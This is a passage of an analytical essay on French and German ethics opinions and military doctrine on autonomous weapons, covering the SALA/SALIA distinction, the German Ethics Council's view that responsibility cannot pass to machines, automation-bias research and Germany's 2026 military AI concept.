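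President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that a human being must "give the green light", because someone has to take responsibility. The first munition meets this requirement if approving the mission is enough, but not if he meant that a human must approve each attack.

### Does the ban exclude anything?

The French technology magazine L'Usine Digitale reported the opinion under the headline *Le Comité d'éthique de la défense approuve sous conditions les armes létales autonomes* ("The defence ethics committee approves autonomous lethal weapons under conditions"), which the government is unlikely to have wanted. The headline doesn't follow the committee's terminology, but it is accurate under the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons.

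The ban doesn't require anyone to give up an existing weapon, because the committee says there are no SALA yet. Jeangène Vilmer's examples of SALIA include the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, and the American drone ship Sea Hunter. *For a Meaningful AI*, a report from France's AI for Humanity initiative, had warned against defining autonomous weapons so broadly that the definition threatened existing capabilities, or so narrowly that it covered none of the relevant systems. The committee's definition doesn't threaten existing capabilities, but it seems too narrow to cover any of the relevant systems.

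Jeangène Vilmer raises this objection himself, asking whether France, by defining SALA as something nobody ever wanted, has legitimised the weapons that armies do want. He calls the concern legitimate but denies that the committee meant to approve anything. He argues that autonomy comes in degrees and that a debate about full autonomy leaves out the weapons armies will acquire. Whether a particular SALIA is acceptable depends on the conditions.

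IMI's *Frankreich* (2021), a note from a German research group that opposes militarisation, also attacks the conditions. IMI complains that they let autonomous systems do almost everything as long as a human takes the final decision, which nobody can take competently at such speed and with so much data. This overstates what the committee asks for, because it does not require a human decision just before a SALIA strikes. Speed remains a problem, but the committee's answer is to have people decide earlier.

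The best argument for the ban is that it protects command before anyone is tempted to give it up. Better learning software will make it easier to build weapons that adapt their mission after losing contact with their commander, and an army that is losing a battle might want one. The ban could also affect existing weapons. The committee insists that the difference between SALA and SALIA cannot depend only on people using a weapon properly. A drone that could extend its own search area would not qualify as a SALIA if the only safeguard were a manual telling operators to switch that function off.

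So the critics are largely right about the ban but less so about the opinion as a whole. Its conditions are more definite than the British or American standards for human involvement. For example, an outsider could say that a commander who launched a SALIA without a time limit had breached them. But the committee, like the Pentagon, sets no maximum area or duration, and it does not forbid attacks on people. In its checklist for legal reviews, it leaves reviewers to decide whether a system should be able to open fire without human intervention "on enemies" or "on enemy systems".

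Even French analysts describe the boundary differently. EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a report from a Paris school of economic intelligence, traces French policy to the committee's opinion but defines a SALA as a weapon that selects and engages a target without *sufficient* human intervention. That definition could include many weapons the committee would accept. A companion report, EGE's *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre*, calls the doctrine France defends abroad ambiguous. It recommends explaining the distinction better, so that people stop seeing it as strategic vagueness, and warns that hostile states could present it as double talk.

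### Research and the minister's response

The committee says France should not make, export or use SALA, and should help prevent others from using them. But it considers research on autonomy in lethal weapons "legitimate and vital". It wants France to keep up scientifically, learn to counter enemy SALA and be able to defend its troops and population against them, without using SALA itself. It also wants strict ethical and legal rules to prevent a gradual slide towards weapons that escape human control.

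The committee does not explain where research ends and manufacture begins. To test a defence against a weapon that changes its behaviour, engineers need something that behaves the same way. A simulation or an unarmed drone might be enough, but an armed prototype would be hard to distinguish from the forbidden weapon. The committee also expects SALIA to help against swarms and very fast missiles, so enemy autonomy gives France a reason to acquire more autonomous systems.

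The ministry's first response was cautious. According to ActuIA, a French news site on artificial intelligence, the ministry promised to study the opinion and condemned any intention to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, which it defined in almost the same way as the committee. Parly would comment once her departments had reviewed the conclusions. In May 2021 she repeated her January 2020 pledge in nearly the same words and added that France "will always say no to killer robots".

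France then submitted a working paper to the Geneva talks, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2021), that it described as building on the committee's recommendations. It proposed that humans always define and validate the rules of use, the rules of engagement and a precise framework for each mission. Humans should also "make critical decisions over the use of force", but this wording leaves open whether they must do so before each strike or only before launch.

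The opinion met a diplomatic need by giving France a definition of the weapons a treaty might ban. In a 2019 answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry had opposed immediately opening negotiations on a treaty to ban "killer robots", partly because no international definition existed. A ban based on the 2021 definition would not interfere with the weapons France planned to develop.

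### French doctrine up to 2026

In 2021 the committee left out decision-support software because the software is not lethal in itself. It began to fill this gap in April 2022 with an opinion on soldiers' digital environment, published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. It went much further in January 2025 with the ministry's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies*, which covers military AI as a whole.

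One of the committee's examples is DeMAIA, a system for Griffon armoured vehicles. Crews struggle to watch the images from six cameras at once, so the software detects people and equipment up to three kilometres away and draws a red rectangle around them. This affects what the crew notices and perhaps what they shoot at, though the software does not fire. The committee's list of possible uses also includes "targeting support, or even targeting".

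The committee insists that people assess the risks and decide whether to accept them. Commanders and operators have the right to decide differently from the software, and intuitive doubts are legitimate. A commander in doubt should check "whenever possible". Soldiers must learn to recognise when a function has become unreliable, and must still be able to fight without AI. The committee also wants the ministry to define the responsibilities of everyone involved, including those who label the training data.

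At the same time, the committee gives commanders more room to automate. It thinks that how much they delegate to a machine should depend on the situation, and that software should, where appropriate, let them adjust the level. It also thinks it must be possible to automate certain tasks in a mass attack, against an enemy's automated weapons or in other intense combat. This is close to Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement".

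These two pieces of advice conflict when a commander is under the most pressure. The committee wants software that can propose reliable "instinctive solutions" to an overloaded decision-maker. But an officer facing thirty incoming drones cannot easily use the right to disagree. That officer is also probably most likely to trust the machine, and training reduces automation bias only if there is time to think.

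The committee also became more permissive about research. In 2021 it asked for a strict ethical and legal framework. In 2025 it still wanted ethical reflection, but said that research programmes must remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions", because France needs to know what an enemy could use, even if ethical reasons prevented its own forces from using it.

France still distinguishes between SALA and SALIA. In an overview of French doctrine, FMES (2025), a strategic studies institute in Toulon, reports that France has decided against developing or using SALA and prefers to concentrate on SALIA. The ministry has also been expanding its research. Clubic's *L'armée française très ambitieuse avec le LARIAD* (2026) describes a joint laboratory that the ministry's AI agency and the engineering school ENSTA founded in February 2026. Its researchers will develop software that lets different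 machines, such as an aerial drone and a ground vehicle, work together.

Parliament has used broader language than the ministry. In a 2026 report, the European affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale questioned whether anyone should be able to transfer the judgement on another person's life or death to a machine. The foreign affairs committee heard in the same year that "significant human control" over such decisions was a fundamental principle. If this requires a human judgement about each victim, it would rule out the first munition in the valley, which the ethics committee's conditions allow.

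The armed forces are under pressure to adopt AI faster. In a report from its 2025–2026 session, the Sénat found that they were still far from using AI on the scale they needed. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *France : le chef de l'armée de Terre veut accélérer l'intégration de l'IA* (2026), the new head of the army, General Jacques de Montgros, called for faster integration of AI and autonomous systems on 26 October 2026 but gave no timetable.

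## The German Ethics Council from 2023: responsibility cannot pass to machines

The French committee assumed that people, not machines, give orders and answer for them. The German Ethics Council has tried to explain why. In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag asked it for an opinion on the relationship between humans and machines, and the council published one on 20 March 2023. The full German text, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), runs to about 400 pages, and the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) is the official English summary.

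The council concludes that machines cannot be responsible for anything because they do not act in the strict sense, and that responsibility stays with the people behind them. It does not apply this conclusion to weapons, so any implications for armed forces are inferred.

### Why machines do not act

The council distinguishes intelligence from reason. A system may be intelligent in that it recognises patterns, learns and draws correct conclusions. Reason also includes finding one's way in the world, taking responsibility for one's actions and giving one's life some coherence. The council lists eight abilities that people need to reason about what to do, including understanding moral terms, weighing conflicting values, grasping a complicated situation intuitively and justifying one's judgement to others. The council accepts that AI may match parts of this list. But it thinks these abilities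 depend on one another, on having a body and on living among other people, so a machine with a few of them would still lack reason.

The council defines action just as narrowly, as only what someone does purposively, intentionally and with control. A man who sneezes and wakes a baby has changed the world without acting. A machine can change it far more, but the council holds that machines have no intentions and therefore carry out operations rather than act.

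The council uses the word "authorship" for what people have and machines lack. People see themselves and others as the originators of events, and they can follow rules they have set for themselves. The experience of being moved by reasons is central to authorship. A driver who brakes for a child does so for a reason, can explain it afterwards, and would deserve blame for choosing not to brake. A car also brakes when its software classifies an object as a pedestrian, but on the council's view no reason has moved it.

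Functionalists would disagree, because they define a mental state by the role it plays between what a system perceives and what it does. In their view, a computer has an intention if something in it plays the role of an intention. The council answers with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers questions in Chinese by following precise instructions. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese but does not, and the same is true of a computer running a program. The council adds that experience has a felt quality that behaviour alone cannot reveal.

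Philosophers have argued about Searle's example for more than forty years, and the council does not settle the debate. Part of its case also rests on reserving the word "action" for humans, partly to avoid applying the concept of an actor too broadly. That is a reason to prefer a definition, but it is not evidence about machines. No machine's performance could prove the council wrong, because under its definition even a perfect simulation of human thought would not amount to having a mind.

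The dispute hardly matters for existing weapons, though, because a functionalist can agree that a loitering munition which compares radar signals with a list has no intentions.

### Who can be responsible

The council describes responsibility as a relation with five parts. Someone is responsible for something, to the people affected, before an authority and under a norm. If a hospital's software overlooks a tumour, the doctor who relied on it may be responsible for the missed diagnosis to the patient, before a court, under the standards of medical care. The software cannot bear that responsibility instead, because in the council's view only natural persons who can act bear moral responsibility. A machine that could bear it would have to count as a person, and the council considers it inappropriate to treat machines as persons now and for the foreseeable future.

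The council also says that legal responsibility cannot pass to machines, but its argument here is weaker. Courts fine companies and order them to pay damages even though companies, like machines, have no minds. A parliament could create something similar for machines, such as a fund to compensate victims. But nobody can reproach or punish a fund, so it could pay compensation for a death without anyone answering for it. The council's moral argument would therefore still hold if its legal one failed.

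People are also responsible for some results they did not intend. The council mentions negligence, in which a person could have recognised a consequence but went ahead. The council admits that it is often hard to say who bears how much responsibility, especially when opaque software connects many people and institutions. It wants those people and institutions to arrange their shared responsibility properly but offers no formula for dividing it.

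### When people may hand over a task

Giving machines work that people used to do can still be acceptable. The council asks whether doing so expands or diminishes human authorship, and it distinguishes both from complete replacement. Software that helps doctors find tumours earlier expands what they and their patients can do, but it may also diminish the doctors' skills if they stop using them. Some psychotherapy apps largely replace the therapist, which gives people quick access to help but raises doubts about quality and privacy.

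People who hand a task over to a machine do not automatically lose authorship, because deciding to hand it over is itself an exercise of authorship. An official who lets software process a thousand applications has made a decision and gained time. The council's main ethical concern is therefore the effect on other people, especially those about whom the machine "decides". The applicants may find that nobody can explain a refusal or consider an unusual case. The council wants the official to be open with applicants about using the software, and to ask who gains and who loses options.

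This test works best when the people who benefit from a machine are also exposed to its mistakes, as patients are. It provides no way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The council acknowledges that such comparisons raise questions of justice and power.

The Council also warns about gradual, unintended changes. People often trust the output of software more than human judgement, so a system that officially only advises may end up making the decisions, while the official who signs remains responsible on paper.

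### What the council has said about weapons

The opinion covers medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, but not defence, and no chapter or recommendation deals with weapons. In its history of AI, Deutscher Ethikrat names the military, alongside industry and research organisations, as a sponsor that helped revive interest in the field in the 1970s and 1980s. In a later section on secondary use and misuse, the council asks developers to consider from the planning stage whether others could use a technology for harm, a problem known as dual use. This request would apply to a drone maker whose software for finding lost hikers could also find soldiers, though the council does not give this example.

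Countercurrents' *Germany's Ethics Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a critical commentary, says the council had "actually nothing" to say about AI-guided weapons. That is fair as a description of the council's recommendations, but the council had addressed the subject before. Its annual conference in June 2017 was on autonomous systems, and one of the four parallel forums was about autonomous weapons. The German Ethics Council's *What will the future with intelligent machines be like?* (2017), a press release, lists these weapons among the systems already in use or almost ready for the market.

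The Deutscher Ethikrat transcript *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017) records the opinions of two guests. Bernhard Koch, of the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, compared killing by robot to moving a patient permanently to a ward run only by robots. The patient might feel more comfortable there, but would be wholly at the mercy of devices that cannot recognise the patient as a human being. Koch accepted robots for limited purposes that people set and can revoke, and thought it irresponsible to send soldiers to clear mines if a machine could do it much more safely. He objected to letting a robot kill because death cannot be revoked.

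Karl Müllner, then the head of the German air force, agreed that nobody should want a future in which robots kill people without human involvement, but said the boundary was extremely hard to draw. German forces already had missiles that flew hundreds of kilometres on their own after launch, but people had made the decision beforehand, when they programmed the missile, chose the target and fired. He also saw no ethical problem with the MANTIS gun, because it is defensive and nobody could react quickly enough by hand.

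Neither guest spoke for the council. The same goes for remarks by individual members. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who worked on the 2023 opinion, says in Euro Security's *KIT expert on current topic*: "We insist that humans continue to have the last word". He was talking about delegation to machines in general. If the sentence applied to weapons, it would seem to require human approval of each attack, which the opinion nowhere demands. (He is not the Grünwald who co-wrote the report on autonomous weapons for the German parliament.)

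The council's mandate helps to explain its silence. By law it advises politicians and legislators mainly on questions in the life sciences. It can take up other subjects, as it did in its opinion on AI, but most of its work has been on medicine and care. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) describes how a newly appointed council chose its subjects in January 2025. Members debated five proposals in public: long-term care, pregnancy, neurotechnology, the extent of state regulation, and the end of life. They voted to write their first opinions on long-term care and neurotechnology and postponed the one on regulation. None of the five proposals debated concerned weapons.

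The Bundestag can influence the council's agenda. In autumn 2025 its president, Julia Klöckner, asked the council to address young people's use of social media, and the council began a short recommendation, which it expected to publish in 2026. Parliament could ask for an opinion on weapons in the same way. As of late 2026, the council does not appear to have issued one.

### The nearest case: welfare offices and the police

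Public administration comes closest to military force, because officials can also impose decisions on people without their consent. The opinion covers software that helps to award benefits, judge whether a child is in danger or predict crime. The German Ethics Council observes that people can become the objects of such a system's "decisions" while the system acts as if it were the subject.

The Council says that the more deeply a decision affects someone's rights, the more critically officials must question the software's broad categories and the more they must consider the individual case. The software must be transparent enough for the authority to give reasons for its decision. Those affected need effective rights to see how the authority reached its decision and to object to it.

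The council does not consider a final human signature a sufficient safeguard. It wants technical and organisational measures that make it harder for officials to accept a recommendation unexamined. Officials normally have to explain why they depart from the software's advice, but not why they follow it. The council suggests considering a reversal of this rule, so that officials would have to justify following the advice instead.

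The council says the police work in an area where basic rights are especially sensitive, but it does not reject predictive policing altogether. It asks the state to weigh the risks to privacy and of discrimination against better protection from danger. Much of this software predicts where burglaries are likely, and a false prediction may only send police to a street where no burglary happens. A false match by an autonomous weapon can kill someone, who then cannot use a right to object.

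### What would follow for a weapon

The requirements below are inferences from the council's general theory. The council has not endorsed any of them.

| What the council holds in general | Inference for weapons | Why the inference is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only people act | The people who choose, launch or approve a weapon do the killing, even when software picks the target | This does not show how specific their decision must be |
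| Responsibility needs a person, a matter, people affected, an authority and a norm | Before an operation, commanders must settle who answers for which decision, and before whom | They may divide it among so many people that each bears very little |
| People answer for unintended results they could have recognised | A commander may not launch a weapon whose errors nobody can estimate | The council sets no acceptable error rate |
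| Delegation must take account of those affected | Planners must consider everyone in the target area, including soldiers who might surrender | Any lethal attack ends its victim's options, whoever carries it out |
| Deeper intrusion calls for more attention to the individual case | A person must judge each human target individually | The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy combatants as a group |
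| People must not follow software unexamined | An operator must be able to justify accepting a proposed target | Someone defending a ship may have only seconds |

Most of these inferences fit the Dutch councils' concept of the wider loop. A commander who sets the target, area and time for a munition acts intentionally and remains the author of the attack, much as Müllner said of long-range missiles. The theory of action therefore does not require a human to approve each strike, though it does rule out blaming the munition, which neither the Dutch councils nor the French committee wanted to do.

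The inference about individual judgement would change much more. If it holds, no commander could send a weapon to find and kill people who match a profile, because nobody would have considered the particular person who dies. But a welfare claimant has a right to a decision about her own circumstances, whereas an enemy soldier may be attacked for being a combatant, and his killer owes him no reasons. Applying the council's rule to the battlefield without adjustment therefore faces the same objection about artillery as the dignity argument.

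A weaker version seems defensible. The law may treat combatants as a group, but whether a particular man belongs to that group, and whether he is trying to surrender, are facts about him. Under this version, someone must judge those facts, or the commander must choose a place and time in which they are not in doubt. If only enemy soldiers occupy a trench, their membership might not be in doubt, but one of them could still have raised his hands to surrender.

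The opinion's discussion of statistical error is also relevant to how people configure a weapon's software. Deutscher Ethikrat explains that reducing one kind of error often increases another, and gives the example of software that estimates whether a child is in danger. Its developers must decide whether it is worse to overlook an endangered child or to take a child from a family without good reason. They make this ethical decision before any social worker uses the program.

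By inference, the same choice arises in target recognition. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are moving through an area and 100 of them are military. At a sensitive setting, the software finds 95 of the military vehicles but also flags 90 of the 900 civilian ones, so nearly half of its proposed targets are wrong. At a strict setting, it finds only 70 military vehicles and flags 9 civilian ones, so about one proposed target in nine is wrong. An engineer who fixes this setting at the factory decides how much danger to civilians is acceptable in order to stop more enemy vehicles. If people are to be responsible for an attack, the commander needs to know the setting and what share of the proposed targets is likely to be wrong in this area, because the same setting produces a larger share of wrong targets when fewer of the vehicles are military.

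The council's medical recommendations are more permissive. If careful studies have shown that an AI application is better than conventional treatment, the council wants all relevant patients to have access to it. Someone who shares Arkin's hope for more lawful robots could infer that an army should use a weapon that demonstrably kills fewer civilians. The comparison fails for the person targeted, who is not a patient and gains nothing, but it partly holds for civilians nearby, so the theory does not directly imply a ban.

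### The responsibility gap

Even if machines cannot be responsible, there may not always be a person who is. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could know and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, and it would then be unfair to blame either of them.

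Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The programmers can say that they warned of the system's limits and could not foresee every choice it would make. The commander can say that nobody ordered the attack on this column. Nobody can punish the aircraft in any meaningful way. Sparrow thought a war could be fought justly only if someone was responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons was wrong.

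The German council agrees with Sparrow that the machine cannot answer for the attack, but its theory of action weakens his premise that the commander is partly excused because the aircraft seems to make a choice of its own. When an officer orders a soldier to guard prisoners and the soldier murders them, the soldier bears most of the blame because he freely decided to kill them. If the council is right, the aircraft that attacks the surrendering soldiers makes no such decision, because it is a device the commander chose to use and not a second agent.

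This leaves Matthias's difficulty about prediction. The usual reply, which the Dutch councils gave in 2015, is that the commander who deploys the weapon is responsible. This reply works well if the commander knew, or should have known, that the aircraft could not recognise a surrender. The commander may not have wanted the attack, but launching the aircraft where soldiers might surrender was reckless or at least negligent. A commander who had no idea what the aircraft would do is no less culpable, because using a lethal weapon without understanding it is a serious fault.

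The reply works less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose engineers tested the aircraft for years, lawyers reviewed it, and the commander used it only as the manual allowed, but the aircraft then bombs the column because of a fault no reasonable test would have found. Blaming the commander would make that officer the "moral crumple zone" that the European Group had worried about. If nobody is blamed, the victims' families have no one to hold responsible, which the Dutch councils accepted in 2021 as a possible outcome.

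Ordinary weapons have the same problem on a smaller scale. A well-maintained bomb may fall on a house because of a hidden defect, and we may call it an accident. Such cases are more likely with autonomous weapons because they encounter more untested situations and more people each make a small part of the decision. This responsibility gap is a good reason to forbid weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and to keep others within tested conditions. It does not show that every autonomous weapon is wrong. If it did, Sparrow's argument would also count against ordinary bombs.

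### Does human approval help?

Requiring a person to approve each target would ensure that someone had made the decision, but that person would be responsible in name only unless they could detect the software's mistakes. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they could.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event about 40 per cent of the time, while those without it missed about 3 per cent. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

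For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who presented the Pentagon's revised directive to reporters, and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers compared how often people switched with how much they knew about AI.

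People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the way the researchers described the system also affected how much people relied on it.

Neither experiment shows how often a trained officer would approve a wrong target. The participants were students or members of the public, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Soldiers have better training but less time, and they may fear the consequences of letting an enemy escape. Professionals also make mistakes, as when the crew of a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn's result suggests that a short course that teaches operators what AI can do, but not how it fails, might leave them at the point on the curve where people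 trust AI most. But the survey compared different people, so it cannot prove that training would have this effect.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 are wrong. If officers accepted two-thirds of the wrong ones, as the students did, six or seven unlawful or mistaken attacks would still go ahead, each with a recorded human approval. Requiring approval would prevent the other three or four, which is worthwhile, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an independent check that removes nearly all errors.

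These experiments are also too short to reveal a danger that Koch described at the 2017 conference. He imagined playing chess against the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, with a computer's help. At first he chooses his own moves. Soon he copies the computer's suggestions because they are better, then he lets it play while he watches, and finally he sees no reason to watch. By then he has forgotten how to play. Koch feared that operators might similarly keep the power to overrule a weapon but lose any standards of their own for doing so.

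The council's suggestion that people should justify following a machine would slow this down. An officer would have to give evidence, apart from the software's output, that a truck is carrying ammunition. An officer who can cite only the software's high score has not checked anything. Officers under pressure could paste the same justification into every form, and a ship's crew facing missiles would have no time to write one. The suggestion suits planned attacks, where people have minutes or hours.

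Armed forces could also measure how well their approval step works by inserting false targets into an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays.

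## German military doctrine up to the 2026 AI concept

The German Ethics Council has not advised on weapons. Since 2018 German governments have rejected weapons beyond human control. In April 2026 the defence ministry added rules for the autonomous weapons it does want. These rules do not require a person to approve every attack.

### A narrowing pledge

In their 2018 coalition agreement, the conservative CDU/CSU and the social democratic SPD rejected autonomous weapons "removed from human control" and said they wanted to outlaw them worldwide. The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP, who governed from 2021, kept the pledge but limited it to *lethal* autonomous weapons that are *completely* removed from human control. The 2025 agreement, again between CDU/CSU and SPD, puts more weight on acquiring technology and lists AI and drones, including armed ones, among the fields the armed forces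 should develop.

"Completely" is the more important addition. A munition that picks its own target inside an area a commander has chosen is not completely beyond human control, so a government can keep the pledge and still buy the munition. Berliner Zeitung's *Bundeswehr* reports that the current government, in an answer to a parliamentary question, published in April 2026, distinguished automated weapons, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons. The government rejects only the last class and wants an international ban on it. The French committee's three classes are very similar.

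The defence ministry and the foreign office have also agreed on an even narrower definition of lethal autonomous weapons. To meet it, a weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force against persons alone. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

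A weapon has to meet all of these conditions. A drone that finds and attacks tanks does not meet them all, even though tanks have crews. A drone that finds and attacks soldiers also falls short if it learns nothing from its attacks or if a commander has set the area it searches. Probably no existing weapon meets all the conditions, and it is hard to see why an army would want one that did. If the Ethics Council is right that machines cannot act for reasons, no weapon could meet them literally, though the ministry explains elsewhere that human terms for what AI does are shorthand.

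The Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, therefore gives up almost nothing by rejecting such weapons, so any real limits have to come from the rules for all other weapons.

### What parliament's technology office told it

The Bundestag's office of technology assessment (TAB) had advised it on this in October 2020. Grünwald and Kehl explained why armed forces want autonomy. An autonomous weapon needs no radio link to a base, and it reacts faster because it does not wait for a signal to travel or for an operator to decide.

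They warned parliament that having a human trigger the weapon is not enough to ensure control, though this is a popular view. In their view, "human in the loop" is far too coarse to settle who is the author of an attack and who is responsible for it once people work with increasingly intelligent machines. Many campaign groups and some states prefer the stricter alternative they set out, which is essentially Article 36's three requirements from 2013.

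Grünwald and Kehl examined whether autonomous weapons could make war more humane, whether they violate human dignity, and who would be legally and morally responsible for their mistakes. They also warned of an arms race and uncontrolled proliferation.

TAB wrote that Germany could use every possibility the CCW offers, or could also work outside it. TAB discussed tools ranging from confidence-building measures and export controls to binding rules or a ban. Unlike a treaty, export controls would be within Germany's own power.

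### The AI concept

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the AI concept of the German defence ministry (BMVg), took effect on 9 April 2026. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported some of its rules on 29 May, after a trade news service had obtained a ministry document, and the ministry published a version of the concept in the summer. This public version is based largely on a classified text, so soldiers may have more detailed rules than outsiders can read.

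The concept covers office software as well as weapons, and most of it is about training, data, testing and administration. Its general instruction is to enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it. Officials must weigh the risks of using AI against the risks of doing without it, including being inferior to an enemy. They should prohibit a use only as a last resort.

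In the short section on human control, the ministry lists nine conditions that Germany and France want all parties to the CCW to commit to. The list is not exhaustive and draws on a declaration on human control that Germany joined in Paris in February 2025.

Four of the conditions concern preparation. People must have adequate training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it. They must also test and certify it to ensure that it is reliable, predictable and secure against unwanted access, and carry out the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires.

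Before a mission, people must be able to set and validate the rules for the weapon's use. They must also define a precise framework that includes the aim, types of target, duration and area. The French committee demanded almost the same framework for a SALIA. People must also be able to observe and evaluate the weapon's reliability.

The last two conditions concern responsibility. People answer for the decision to use the weapon, for the settings they chose and for any violation of the law of war. They may use it only within a responsible chain of command, where orders come from human superiors. A weapon that gave itself a new mission would break this rule, as it would in France.

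None of the nine conditions requires a person to approve a particular attack. The ministry's reason, given in its chapter on ethics, is that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". Interaction takes place in the selection and attack of targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires it. How much is necessary depends on the operation, and less may be needed in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

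On this view, a commander who has set the framework controls the weapon even if nobody takes further action when it finds a target, as in the Dutch councils' "wider loop". The German text is more specific than Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", because an outsider could judge that a commander who set no time limit had violated it.

### Which decisions stay with people

| Decision | What the concept provides | What it leaves open |
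|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the weapon | People decide and are responsible | How senior they must be |
| What it may attack | People set the types of target | Whether human beings can be one of the types |
| Where and for how long | People set the area and duration | Any maximum |
| Which individual target to attack | Human interaction "whenever possible" | When it counts as impossible, and who judges that |
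| Whether to stop an attack | Nothing specific in the nine conditions | Whether operators must always be able to intervene |
| How reliable the weapon must be | Tests, and error tolerances that officials fix in advance | The tolerances themselves |

Despite the gap on stopping an attack, the legal duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack still applies. Berliner Zeitung reports that the government reaffirmed this duty in a statement the Bundestag published on 16 November 2026. The duty is different from a requirement to design weapons so that somebody can stop an attack.

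The row on individual targets is the most important, and official statements on it are the hardest to reconcile. In its concept, the BMVg describes AI as a tool that supports decisions, not as an autonomous decision-maker. On its website, the Bundeswehr (2026) assures the public that people will continue to make the important decisions. Sonnewald reported in *KI und Krieg* from a defence technology fair in October that the Bundeswehr still holds to the principle of "human in the loop", meaning that a person must release the weapon. In November a ministry spokesperson told the Berliner Zeitung for its article *„Atomkrieg aus Versehen“* that the decision to use military force must remain with people "without gaps".

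These statements are compatible with the concept if they refer to the decision to launch, but the concept contradicts them if they mean that somebody approves each strike. The newspaper noticed that the ministry's answer did not make clear which was meant. It had also asked which weapons with autonomous functions the Bundeswehr uses or is buying, and the ministry named none.

### Responsibility, learning and changing principles

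The 2026 AI concept requires somebody to name "a responsible person or system component" for every decision. Taken literally, this allows software to be responsible, which the Ethics Council considers impossible.

The rule is probably meant to help investigators. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, they need to know whether the camera, the recognition software or the operator was at fault. The ministry also clearly places responsibility for weapons on people in its nine conditions. But it should have used different words for identifying the component that failed and naming who answers for the failure.

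The testing rules are better. Experts who did not develop a system must check it before use and again after every retraining. High-risk systems must also pass a set of tests without a single software failure. As a rule, the ministry wants to keep learning separate from operation so that no system ends up in an undefined state. Technicians may send an update to a weapon during a mission, but only after validating the new version. The French committee is more permissive, since it accepts, under certain conditions, software that changes its own rules in flight.

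For safety-critical uses, the system has to record every step that led to a decision. Staff must be able to recognise implausible suggestions. In critical areas they must also keep practising without AI, because they may otherwise lose skills they would need if an enemy disrupted it. Bernhard Koch described this danger with his example of a chess player who forgets how to play.

Another passage weakens all of this somewhat, because the ministry wants to take into account that moral preferences change in crises and wars. It would keep reviewing its ethical principles and adapt them if necessary, partly to face an enemy who does not share them. The principles would have to stay within international law, but the law leaves most questions about human control open. Principles also give little protection during a war if commanders can expect them to change.

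### Weber's objection and Sauer's defence

Experts disagree about whether the concept is vague or sensibly flexible. Presse Augsburg, citing the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung, quotes both sides. Jutta Weber, a technology researcher at Paderborn University, objects that the text leaves completely open where a human must decide in the "kill chain", the sequence of finding, selecting and attacking a target. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, calls the concept almost a textbook example because it does justice to a complex subject.

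Sauer had explained his reasons in an Industriemagazin interview, *Politologe Sauer*. He gave the example of a frigate on the high seas facing nine fast anti-ship missiles, the kind of emergency behind the American exemptions for ships. He thinks the machine should act autonomously in that situation, without anyone trying to intervene by hand.

He still considers human control necessary there. People must know the situation and understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will do and, where appropriate, influence it. They must then also take responsibility. Designers create part of this control when they build the weapon, and operators exercise the rest when they use it. He also does not welcome every increase in speed and, according to Sonnewald, warns that people will eventually become a bottleneck if the development continues unchecked.

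Weber is right about the text. Interaction "whenever possible" reads like a description of what usually happens, and the remark about cities means only that less interaction may be necessary elsewhere. Suppose a commander sends a munition into a town for twenty minutes to find and attack armed vehicles, although an operator would have had time to check each one. The commander has set the type of target, the area and the duration. Probably no one could show from the public rules alone that this was a breach.

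The ministry names no compulsory human decision for any particular kind of weapon. Sauer's frigate is a good reason not to require the same decision for every weapon, but the ministry could still set different requirements for different kinds. It could say that switching on the system is enough for missile defence at sea, that a munition aimed at tanks in open country needs an approved area and time, and that a person must approve each target in a town. Such a list would also tell Weber where a human has to decide. It would need exceptions and regular updates, as most military rules do.

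The frigate example is also an easy case because missiles carry no people, few civilians are on the high seas, and the crew knows roughly what the system will shoot at. Sauer's test is harder to meet on land, where the situation can change while the munition is searching. The concept requires predictability, as Sauer does, but its nine conditions do not include the ability to influence the weapon after launch.

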